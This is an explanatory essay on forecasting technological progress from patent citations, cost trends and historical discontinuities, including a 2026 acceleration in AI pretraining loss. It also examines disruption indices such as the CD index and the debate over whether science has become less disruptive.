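Forecasts of research areas predict how much people will publish, which is a poor guide to how fast a technology is improving. A buyer choosing between two kinds of battery needs to know which is improving faster. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites earlier work by Magee's group at MIT that found steady exponential improvement even in technologies whose patent counts were not growing exponentially. The group has since tried to estimate the speed of improvement from the pattern of citations between patents, largely ignoring the number of patents.

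### Improvement rates from citations

The starting point is a regularity that researchers have documented since 1965. The performance of a technology tends to rise by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage differs greatly between technologies. Gordon Moore of Intel noticed this in the number of transistors on a chip, and Singh and colleagues call the broader pattern the generalised Moore's law:

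Q(t) = Q0 exp(k(t − t0))

Q measures performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Q0 is its value in the starting year t0, and k is the rate of improvement. With k = 0.4, performance doubles in under two years. Each data point is the best performance anyone had achieved by that date. Unlike the S-curves that analysts fit to document counts, the formula has no ceiling. Singh and colleagues argue that the flattening seen in a single firm's products does not last across a whole technology.

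They apply the formula to a technological domain, a set of devices that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. Batteries and flywheels both store energy, but they belong to different domains because they work on different principles.

Measuring k directly takes decades of performance data, which researchers had for only about 30 domains, holding less than 15 per cent of US patents. Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee looked for a patent measure that would reproduce the known rates. The best by far was centrality. A patent's centrality is high when many chains of citations from older patents to newer ones run through it. In a simplified version, a patent that builds, directly or indirectly, on 10 earlier patents and leads to 20 later ones connects 200 pairs. A patent that cites no earlier patents connects no pairs, even if many later patents cite it.

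Average centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the observed improvement rate across the 30 technologies. A plausible reason is that inventors mostly combine existing ideas, and a domain that is more central in the citation network has more of them to draw on.

A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the improvement rates, which leaves a wide margin of error for any one domain. Suppose the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical domain's rate differs from the average by a factor of 2.7. After allowing for centrality, the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, which is a factor of 1.8. An estimate of 20 per cent a year would then have a one-standard-deviation range of about 11 to 36 per cent.

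### Rates for almost every patented technology

Singh and colleagues extended the estimates to 1,757 domains containing 97 per cent of all US patents. The US patent office used to label each patent under two classification systems. The researchers examined every overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other, and kept as domains those with enough patents to analyse.

Estimated rates of improvement run from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 per cent a year, for the management of networks that run client-server applications. Performance takes 37 years to double at the lowest rate and more than triples every year at the highest. The rates depend little on how many patents a domain has, so a ranking by patent count would not have found the fastest-improving domains.

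Estimated improvement rates give investors and ministries information that patent counts don't, since a large domain may be improving slowly and a small one quickly. But the domains with the highest estimated rates are mostly software, and Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured the long-run performance of software. There is therefore little or no data for checking most of the highest estimates.

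The method also requires a domain that already has enough patents and citations to analyse. The two classification systems ran side by side only until mid-2015, so domains formed since then would need their boundaries drawn another way. The estimate is also a single constant, k, so if a domain speeds up after a discovery, an estimate based on earlier citations will reflect the earlier pace.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

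Even a well-measured trend becomes less reliable the further ahead a forecaster extends it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this decline using the costs of 53 technologies. They took past dates, forecast later costs from the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

Cost trends differ greatly between technologies. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three with no long-term direction. The cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen two- or threefold since the first commercial plants. The price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013.

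Farmer and Lafond describe each technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the logarithms and treated each year's departure from it as temporary. In a random walk the shocks persist, so if a shortage raises the price by 20 per cent this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price.

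The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value of y plus τ times the estimated drift. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the error to expect:

average squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, which pile up year by year. The second comes from getting the drift wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and any mistake in it multiplies with every year of the forecast, so its square grows with τ².

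A hypothetical technology costs $100 today. Over the past 20 years, the logarithm of its cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with K = 0.15.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range for about two-thirds of outcomes | Chance that the cost has not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $78 to $106 | 26% |
| 5 | $61 | $42 to $88 | 9% |
| 10 | $37 | $21 to $66 | 4% |
| 20 | $14 | $5 to $35 | 2% |

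The forecast's proportional range widens with time, from 17 per cent either way after one year to a factor of 2.6 after twenty. But a fall in cost also becomes more certain, because over long periods the drift outweighs the shocks. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost as much or more in 2030 as in 2013, and the price has since fallen a long way.

With only 5 yearly changes in the data, the ten-year range in the example becomes $16 to $84, and the chance that the cost does not fall rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Two-thirds of the squared error now comes from uncertainty about the drift. Young technologies often have cost records this short.

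The simple model understated the errors somewhat. Farmer and Lafond matched the observed errors well by allowing part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. They also stress that data on production, patents or research spending may improve forecasts. Lafond and colleagues tested production data using the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Across 51 products, it did about as well as a plain time trend, because production usually grows at a steady rate too, which makes the two models nearly equivalent.

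The trend broke for a few of the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but the record includes the errors from these breaks, and the forecasts held up despite them. The error range therefore allows for breaks at the frequency found in this sample, but it can't show which technology will break from its trend, or when. The sample may also make the method look more accurate than it is, since people tend to keep long cost records for technologies that lasted.

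Comparing the trends of two technologies comes closer to forecasting a displacement. Farmer and Lafond estimate the probability that one technology will undercut another by a given date. The same arithmetic works for performance. Suppose a new kind of energy storage performs a tenth as well as the established kind, but improves with k = 0.30 while the established kind improves with k = 0.05. The new kind catches up after ln(10) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 9.2 years. If 0.30 is a patent-based estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.8 either way, catching up could take anywhere from 5 to 20 years. That range is still useful to a manufacturer of the established kind, provided that the new kind already exists and customers care about the measure being compared.

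### Jumps worth a century of progress

The research group AI Impacts collected historical cases to find out how often technologies depart abruptly from their trends and whether AI might do the same. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures jumps in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new result of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. The investigation classes jumps of more than 100 years as large. A researcher then called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

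*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 trends (38 in its final tally) and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 13 m to 62.5 m |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week to hours or less |
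| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Restored the link after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times faster than the best liners |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Nearly doubled |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT | About 2 to about 4,500 |
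| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York with a weapon | About 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | About 30 K to over 90 K |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. This is weak evidence about technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It then picked measures partly by how likely they seemed to contain a jump. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that 12 of those 20 are dramatic enough for people to suggest. A sample of those 12 and 26 trends without a large jump would show a rate of 32 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

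AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls its frequency a loose upper bound. The group may also have missed some jumps, because it studied several trends only over limited periods. If its estimate of about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump per trend each year held for all 1,757 domains on Singh and colleagues' map, there would still be nearly two large jumps a year. But a forecaster trying to name the domain would face a base rate of about one in a thousand.

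The measured size of a jump also depends on the trend assumed for earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if earlier growth in ship size was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if that growth was accelerating along a hyperbola, which fits the naval ships used for comparison better. Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes large ones much easier to achieve in slow fields. A century of progress on an exponential trend is a 2.7-fold improvement if k = 0.01, but a factor of about 10^17 if k = 0.4, which no invention will deliver at once.

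Partly for that reason, a jump on this list is a poor guide to whether a technology displaced anything. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The neural network AlexNet started the rush into deep learning in 2012, but it was only a few years ahead of a short trend in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and did not qualify even as a ten-year jump.

Grace thinks that an attentive observer could have foreseen one of the ten. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a ballistic missile must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean. Anyone following both trends could have predicted that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets reached that speed. Transatlantic flight was similar. Aircraft had been gaining speed for years, but those gains did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until aircraft could fly that far.

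The scientific literature contained an early sign of a large jump in the temperature at which materials can superconduct, or carry current without resistance. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and a year later a related material did so at a much higher one. The kind of material found in 1986 was more surprising than the temperature, so a reader who knew the theory had a better chance of seeing the result's importance than someone extending the temperature trend.

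A jump may signal a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 K a year, compared with 0.41 K before. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster should re-estimate k after a jump, because the old rate is probably out of date.

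### The break in AI pretraining in 2026

A change of pace can also go unseen for months because the only measurements are private. Companies first train a language model to predict text across an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's internal record of this loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the decision to publish had taken some thought because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands.

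Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. The loss, measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On the fitted lines, the loss fell as much in the nine months after the break as it would have in about five years at the old rate. AI Impacts would not count that as even a ten-year jump, though it is a large change in the rate of progress.

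The size of the break is less certain than its existence. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times as fast, depending on how the lines are fitted. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test uses a small amount of text and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into units. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

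Techkoll reports, however, that two broad indices of what AI models can do show no break at that time. Pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet OpenAI's models became much more capable through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic on 4 December. Techkoll reports that this curve also steepened in 2026, though less clearly. Whether AI appeared to accelerate earlier, around the arrival of models that reason step by step, also depended on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a single straight line with no break fitted one of its four measures best.

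No known patent or publication trend signalled the 2026 break in advance. Patents could hardly have done so, because applications are published after an 18-month delay, and only those filed by August 2024 would have been public when the break came.

Public research records earlier progress, but citation databases mostly miss it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. An analyst counting papers on model design would therefore have been tracking the smaller source of progress. The experiments used far less computing power than the leading companies do, and the paper appeared in September 2026,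 seven months after the break.

The best clues to the break were in company statements and trade reporting. gw (2026) argues in a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, that public information largely explains it. Industry analysts had reported that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Brockman's remark came too late to be a forecast, but the analysts' reports came earlier. Someone who believed them could have guessed that a backlog of improvements was building up, though not when OpenAI would be able to use it.

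## Measuring disruption after the fact

Few technologies have a performance record long enough to show a jump like those AI Impacts collected. Patents and papers cover far more technologies, so researchers have tried to infer disruption from what later authors cite and how later inventors describe their work.

### The CD index

The CD index of Funk and Owen-Smith sorts later works into three groups. For the paper or patent to be scored, called the focal work, let n_i be the number of later works that cite it but none of its references. Let n_j be the number that cite both the focal work and at least one of its references, and n_k the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal work. Then

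CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k).

Suppose 30 later papers cite only the focal paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only the references. The paper's disruption score is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 60) = 0.20. The score would be 1 if all 100 cited only the focal paper, and −1 if all 100 cited both.

A score near 0 can mean that authors are evenly split or that the references are widely cited. If 960 papers instead of 60 cite only the references, the score falls to 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, even though citations to the focal paper haven't changed.

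A work with no recorded references always gets the highest score if it has been cited at least once. Later works have no listed references to cite, so n_j and n_k are both 0 and the formula becomes n_i / n_i = 1. The index therefore cannot distinguish a missing reference list from a complete break with the past.

The disruption index is also unstable for papers with few citations. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with three citations scores 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite it but not its references and the third cites both. One more paper citing both would lower the score to 0.

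Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index can also give two reports of the same discovery different scores. If two teams make the same discovery at the same time and only one cites the other, later papers that cite both add to n_j for the team that cited the other, but not necessarily for the team that was cited. Kim and colleagues propose a measure that instead compares the positions of a work's predecessors and successors in the citation network.

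### Comparing the wording of patents

Citations are of little use for older inventions, because the US patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876 received its first recorded citation in 1956. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, therefore compared the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that an important patent differs from what came before it and resembles what comes after:

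importance = total similarity to patents filed in the next years / total similarity to patents filed in the previous five years.

The forward period can be as long as ten years. The similarity between two patents runs from 0, when they share no terms, to 1, when they use the same terms in the same proportions. A term counts for more if it is frequent in the patent and was rare in patents that predate the older of the two. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Tens of thousands of later patents use the phrase, so it would count as common if rarity were measured over the whole period, but Kelly and colleagues count it as rare because it was rare in 1888.

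One of their examples is Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent. No patent from the previous five years resembled it closely, but sixteen from the next five years did, all for improvements to sewing machines.

To test the measure, the team compiled about 250 historically significant patents from online lists, ranging from the telegraph to Google's PageRank. These ranked on average at the 74th percentile of all patents, and at the 78th among patents of the same year. Random patents would average the 50th. Citation counts put the same inventions at the 54th and 69th percentiles, even though they included all citations up to the present. But the team's measure put pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. Kelly and colleagues warn that it may undervalue inventions that took a long time to have an effect, and patents whose text was badly digitised.

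One study classifies the top tenth of patents, about 900,000 out of nine million, as breakthroughs. Even a measure that placed every historic invention in that group would leave an analyst with a very long list.

### How long the scores take

Both measures need years of later documents. The usual version of the CD index, CD5, counts works from the five years after publication, so a paper that appears in December 2026 cannot have a complete score before December 2031. The text measure counts later patents by filing date, but these are usually not published until 18 months after filing. A ten-year score is therefore complete about eleven and a half years after the focal patent's filing, and a one-year score after about two and a half. Both measures can identify disruption only after others have responded to it, so neither can forecast it.

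The text measure can identify an important patent sooner than citations can, though the advantage is modest. Among patents filed by the same organisation in the same technical class and year, Kelly and colleagues found that one at the 90th percentile of importance on this measure later received 20 to 25 per cent more citations than the median patent. This held after they allowed for the citations each patent already had, and even when they used only a year or so of later patents.

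Early CD scores are less reliable because they change over time. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, calculated scores for 5,984,118 papers five and ten years after publication, and more than 60 per cent of the papers scored higher at ten years. Waiting longer can even reverse a finding. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, report that larger teams appear slightly more disruptive over five years, but less disruptive over periods longer than about ten. They suggest that small teams take longer to accumulate citations.

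A forecaster can still try to predict the scores. They could train a model in 2026 on papers published up to 2021, whose five-year scores are now complete, and start checking its forecasts for new papers in 2031. The model would also reproduce any errors in the scores, and researchers have long disputed how large those errors are.

### Is disruption declining?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive, based on CD5 scores for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010 the average for patents in computing and communications fell from 0.30 to 0.06. Park, Leahey and Funk attributed the decline partly to researchers and inventors relying on a narrower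 range of earlier work.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, trace most of the fall to missing references. They found that a bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 out of the published histograms, though the averages included them. These were only 4 to 5 per cent of the total, but a few such works can greatly raise an average. If 10 per cent of papers in an early year score 1 because their references are missing, and the rest average 0.01, the overall average is 0.109. If better records later cut the 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the average drops to 0.02, a fall of more than 80 per cent without any change in the research.

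When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. In the open database SciSciNet, 97 per cent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The team checked a random sample of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents cited earlier work. They also shuffled the citations, keeping the number that each work made and received. The decline appeared in the shuffled network too, because works without recorded references still had none.

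The decline in patent scores has a more specific explanation. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that the 2023 study had left out every citation to a patent published before 1976. One patent issued in 1980 cites 13 others, all from 1958 to 1974, so the study treated it as citing nothing. In total, 38 per cent of patents from 1980 appeared to cite nothing, but under 2 per cent actually did. Restoring the old citations lowered the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09 and removed 88 per cent of the decline. The number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, but their share fell because the total number of patents grew faster.

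Park, Leahey and Funk answered their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They added the critics' correction, a variable marking works without references, to the statistical model from the 2023 study. Predicted disruption scores still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. The fall for papers is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel Prize (0.131).

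They also criticized the critics' data. The proportion of works without references is about three times as high in SciSciNet as in their own source, the commercial database Web of Science. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science. It had properly recorded the references of 45 of those, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. They add that some works really have no references, including several founding patents in biotechnology. They also argue that shuffling is bound to reproduce much of the trend because it preserves n_k. When the index omits n_k, the score still falls in the real network but stays flat in the shuffled one.

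*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, nearly three years after its submission, and a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk the same day. The critique's title had been softened to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis said in a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, stressed that one in five works in the critics' sample was an editorial, obituary, book review or children's book rather than research. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst replies that his team had also reconstructed the Web of Science analysis, and Funk says that they did so improperly.

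Much of the evidence on papers is compatible. The remaining fall of 0.082 is about a fifth of the drops first reported for the social and physical sciences, which were 0.48 and 0.36. The comparison is rough, because the statistical model also allows for other changes in citation practice, but it suggests that missing references and changing habits explain most of the original decline and that a smaller decline remains. The remaining fall is statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers almost any difference would be. The comparison with Nobel papers does not show that the fall is large either, because it may equally reflect how weakly the index separates Nobel papers from ordinary ones.

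The evidence on patents is weaker. Marking patents that have no recorded references does not correct for patents that are missing only some, and partly missing references can also raise the disruption score. In 1980, under 2 per cent of patents truly had no references, too few to justify keeping in the analysis the 38 per cent that only appeared to have none.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that, even without missing data, the index falls over time because the output of papers and patents keeps growing. More papers with longer reference lists increase n_k, the number of works that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself, and a larger n_k pulls the score towards 0.

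Those who think disruption is declining point to the number of studies that agree. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, catalogues 105 studies, most of which report a fall. Some use no citations and instead measure the wording of patents, the rate at which firms displace one another, or the similarity between car models. But many of the 105 apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, so they are not 105 independent tests. Studies of products may also have a version of the 1976 problem, because the first products in any data set have few recorded predecessors and are likely to look original. The catalogue includes some exceptions, such as a rise in the disruptiveness of AI research after 2014 and a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008.

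A falling average disruption score need not mean that forecasters have fewer highly disruptive papers to find. One of the catalogued studies, covering 41 million papers, found that the share with a score above 0 fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, forecasters must find about as many highly disruptive papers as in 1965 among far more papers, so the base rate is lower and precision is harder to achieve.

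### What the index measures

Even with perfect data, it is not obvious what a high score means. Lin and colleagues split the formula into two parts:

The CD index measures how disruptive a paper or patent was, using the citations made by later works. It is defined as CD = d / (1 + R), where d = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j) and R = n_k / (n_i + n_j). Here n_i is the number of later works that cite the paper or patent but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself.

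The first part, d, depends only on works that cite the focal paper, and measures whether they tend to cite it alone or with its references. The second, R, is the number of works that cite the references but not the focal paper, divided by the number that cite the focal paper. In the example with 30, 10 and 60 papers, d = 0.5 and R = 1.5, which gives 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.20 as before.

A few of a paper's references usually attract most of the citations to its reference list. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference received on average 40 per cent of those citations. R therefore depends mainly on that one reference, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the index measures how far a paper displaces its most-cited reference. In their data, the median paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, which is why most scores are close to 0. Only about 1 per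 cent of papers had more citations than their most-cited reference.

James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix has a disruption score of 0.96, while a 1999 paper from the Human Genome Project with a similar number of citations scores −0.017. The double helix paper's most-cited reference is Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's proposal that DNA has three strands, which the double helix proved wrong. This resembles the kind of disruption that matters for technology, in which a new approach to a problem replaces an old one. Among 49,077 highly cited papers with scores above 0.2, 52 per cent shared a field with their most-cited reference, against 1.4 per cent expected by chance.

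Authors can stop citing a work that is still valid. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers has a disruption score of 0.71, and its most-cited reference is Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. Gödel's theorems still stand, but Turing gave later researchers a more convenient starting point.

Citation habits also vary between countries. Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed data from a 2026 study in *Science* that had used the index to argue that younger researchers are more disruptive. Iraq (57.5 per cent) and Nigeria (56 per cent) had the largest shares of papers scoring above 0. China's share was 26.9 per cent, though its researchers' careers were about as long on average as those in Iraq and Nigeria. Larrègue and Gingras find it more plausible that the index picks up local referencing practices, such as citing national work instead of widely shared international references. Newig,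 Rose and colleagues argue in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* that high scores in those fields may often reflect fragmentation, or old ideas presented as new.

### Tests against prizes

Researchers usually validate a disruption index by checking whether it ranks celebrated papers above ordinary ones. The standard measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen celebrated paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

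Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, ran this test because they suspected that the CD index gives lower scores to papers with long reference lists. The more works a paper cites, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it also cites one of those works. They found that the average score turns negative at about 11 references and is lowest at about 30. Their alternative, 1D, calculates the CD index against one reference at a time and averages the results. It was far better at identifying prize-winning papers.

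Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that 1D rewards fame instead of disruption. Take a paper with 1,000 citations and a reference with 400. Even if all 400 papers that cited the reference also cited the paper, 600 papers cited only the paper (n_i), 400 cited both (n_j) and none cited only the reference (n_k), so the score is 0.2. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper cannot produce a negative score. Highly cited papers have many such references, so nearly all of them look disruptive.

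One example is a Nobel-winning 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium atoms. Another team had just done so in rubidium, and the sodium experiment extended that result without replacing it. The sodium paper's CD score of −0.55 fits that history, but its 1D score is +0.61. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 have negative CD scores, and 106 of those have positive 1D scores. Ignoring the minus signs on the CD index raised its AUC for identifying Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89, because prize-winning papers are common at both ends of the scale.

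In November 2026 Zhou and colleagues tested both measures and six others on 10.7 million papers published between 1990 and 2020. The table shows their AUCs alongside those of Huang and Xie, whose sample starts earlier.

| Celebrated papers | CD, Huang and Xie | 1D, Huang and Xie | CD, Zhou and colleagues | 1D, Zhou and colleagues | Citation count, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
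| Turing Award (computing) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A plain count of citations beat all eight indices in every category. Zhou and colleagues' two main requirements were that an index should do better than chance on every list and that adding it to the citation count should improve the result by at least 1 per cent. Three indices, including 1D, met the first requirement. Five, including the CD index, met the second, but only for the 35 papers linked to the Turing Award. No index met both. The CD index falls as reference lists lengthen, as Huang and Xie said, but 1D rises with them even more strongly. 1D also rates review articles, which summarise existing work, as more disruptive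 on average than original research.

The indices may still be useful, because prizes are awarded for importance, and important work can consolidate a field. Prize-winning papers are also so heavily cited that hardly any measure could identify them better than the citation count does. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the field needs lists of papers that experts judge disruptive but that have not won major prizes.

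Lin and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 survey in which twenty scientists named 190 papers that had either disrupted or consolidated their fields. The CD index separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83, which is the best evidence so far that the index measures disruption. But the sample is small, and the scientists named well-known papers whose influence was already clear.

Ashouri and colleagues used patents that earned their inventors a place in the US National Inventors Hall of Fame to work out how to combine a patent's impact, novelty and disruptiveness. They found that none of the three can make up for a lack of another, and that the weakest largely determines whether a patent resembles those in the Hall of Fame. Impact and disruptiveness both depend on later citations, so an analyst can estimate only novelty when a patent first appears.

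## Looking for early signs in single patents and papers

On the day a paper or patent appears, an analyst has its text, its references and its technical class, but no forward citations. Several groups have tried to identify breakthroughs from that information alone, or with the little more that accumulates in the first few years. Their results depend heavily on what they count as success, and on whether they made the forecast before anyone could know the outcome.

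### Unusual combinations

Many researchers who study innovation think of new ideas as combinations of old ones. If they are right, a paper's reference list should partly show how unusual its combination is.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, tested this on 17.9 million papers. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, they noted the two journals and counted how often papers published that year cited those journals together. They compared this count with the count expected by chance, which they estimated by randomly swapping citations between papers while preserving how many each paper made and received. The resulting z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the real count is above or below the expected one. In 1980, the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* were a conventional pairing, with a z-score of 21.55, while *Tetrahedron*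 and *Life Sciences* were an unusual one, with a z-score of −17.67.

A paper has many such pairs, so the team summarised them with two numbers. The median z-score measures how conventional the references are overall. The 10th percentile shows whether the paper also has some unusual pairs. The team counted a paper as having them if this figure was below zero, and about 41 per cent of papers did. The team defined a hit as a paper among the 5 per cent most cited over the eight years after publication, so the base rate was 5 per cent. The table shows the hit rates for papers from 1990 to 2000.

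| References on the whole | With some unusual pairs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the typical paper | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than the typical paper | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers that added a few unusual pairs to a very conventional base were nearly twice as likely as average to become hits, but an analyst who flagged all of them would still have been wrong about 91% of the time. Papers with unusual pairs and a less conventional base were barely more likely than average to become hits, and a paper that broke with its field would probably belong in that group.

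Heavy citation also differs from disruption. A paper that draws on several distant fields is unlikely to displace any single predecessor, and earlier studies have found that atypical papers tend to score lower on the CD index. Among patents, the relationship depends on the measure. *Innovation beyond intention* (He, Lee and Lee, 2024) scored 3.4 million US patents on how much they reuse similar technology from distant fields. A patent's lowest reuse score had a clear linear relation to its CD index, but its highest score did not.

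Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) used a stricter definition of novelty in *Bias against novelty in science*. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant parts of science. Of 1,056,936 papers published in 2001, only 11 per cent cited such a pair. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent of its field, and followed its citations for 14 years.

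Highly novel papers were riskier. Their citation counts had a 15 per cent wider spread than those of comparable papers with no new pairs, and their odds of being among the 1 per cent most cited were 40 per cent higher. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary papers reach that top group, about 14 in 1,000 highly novel ones do. This difference would help a funder with a large portfolio far more than someone trying to name the next breakthrough.

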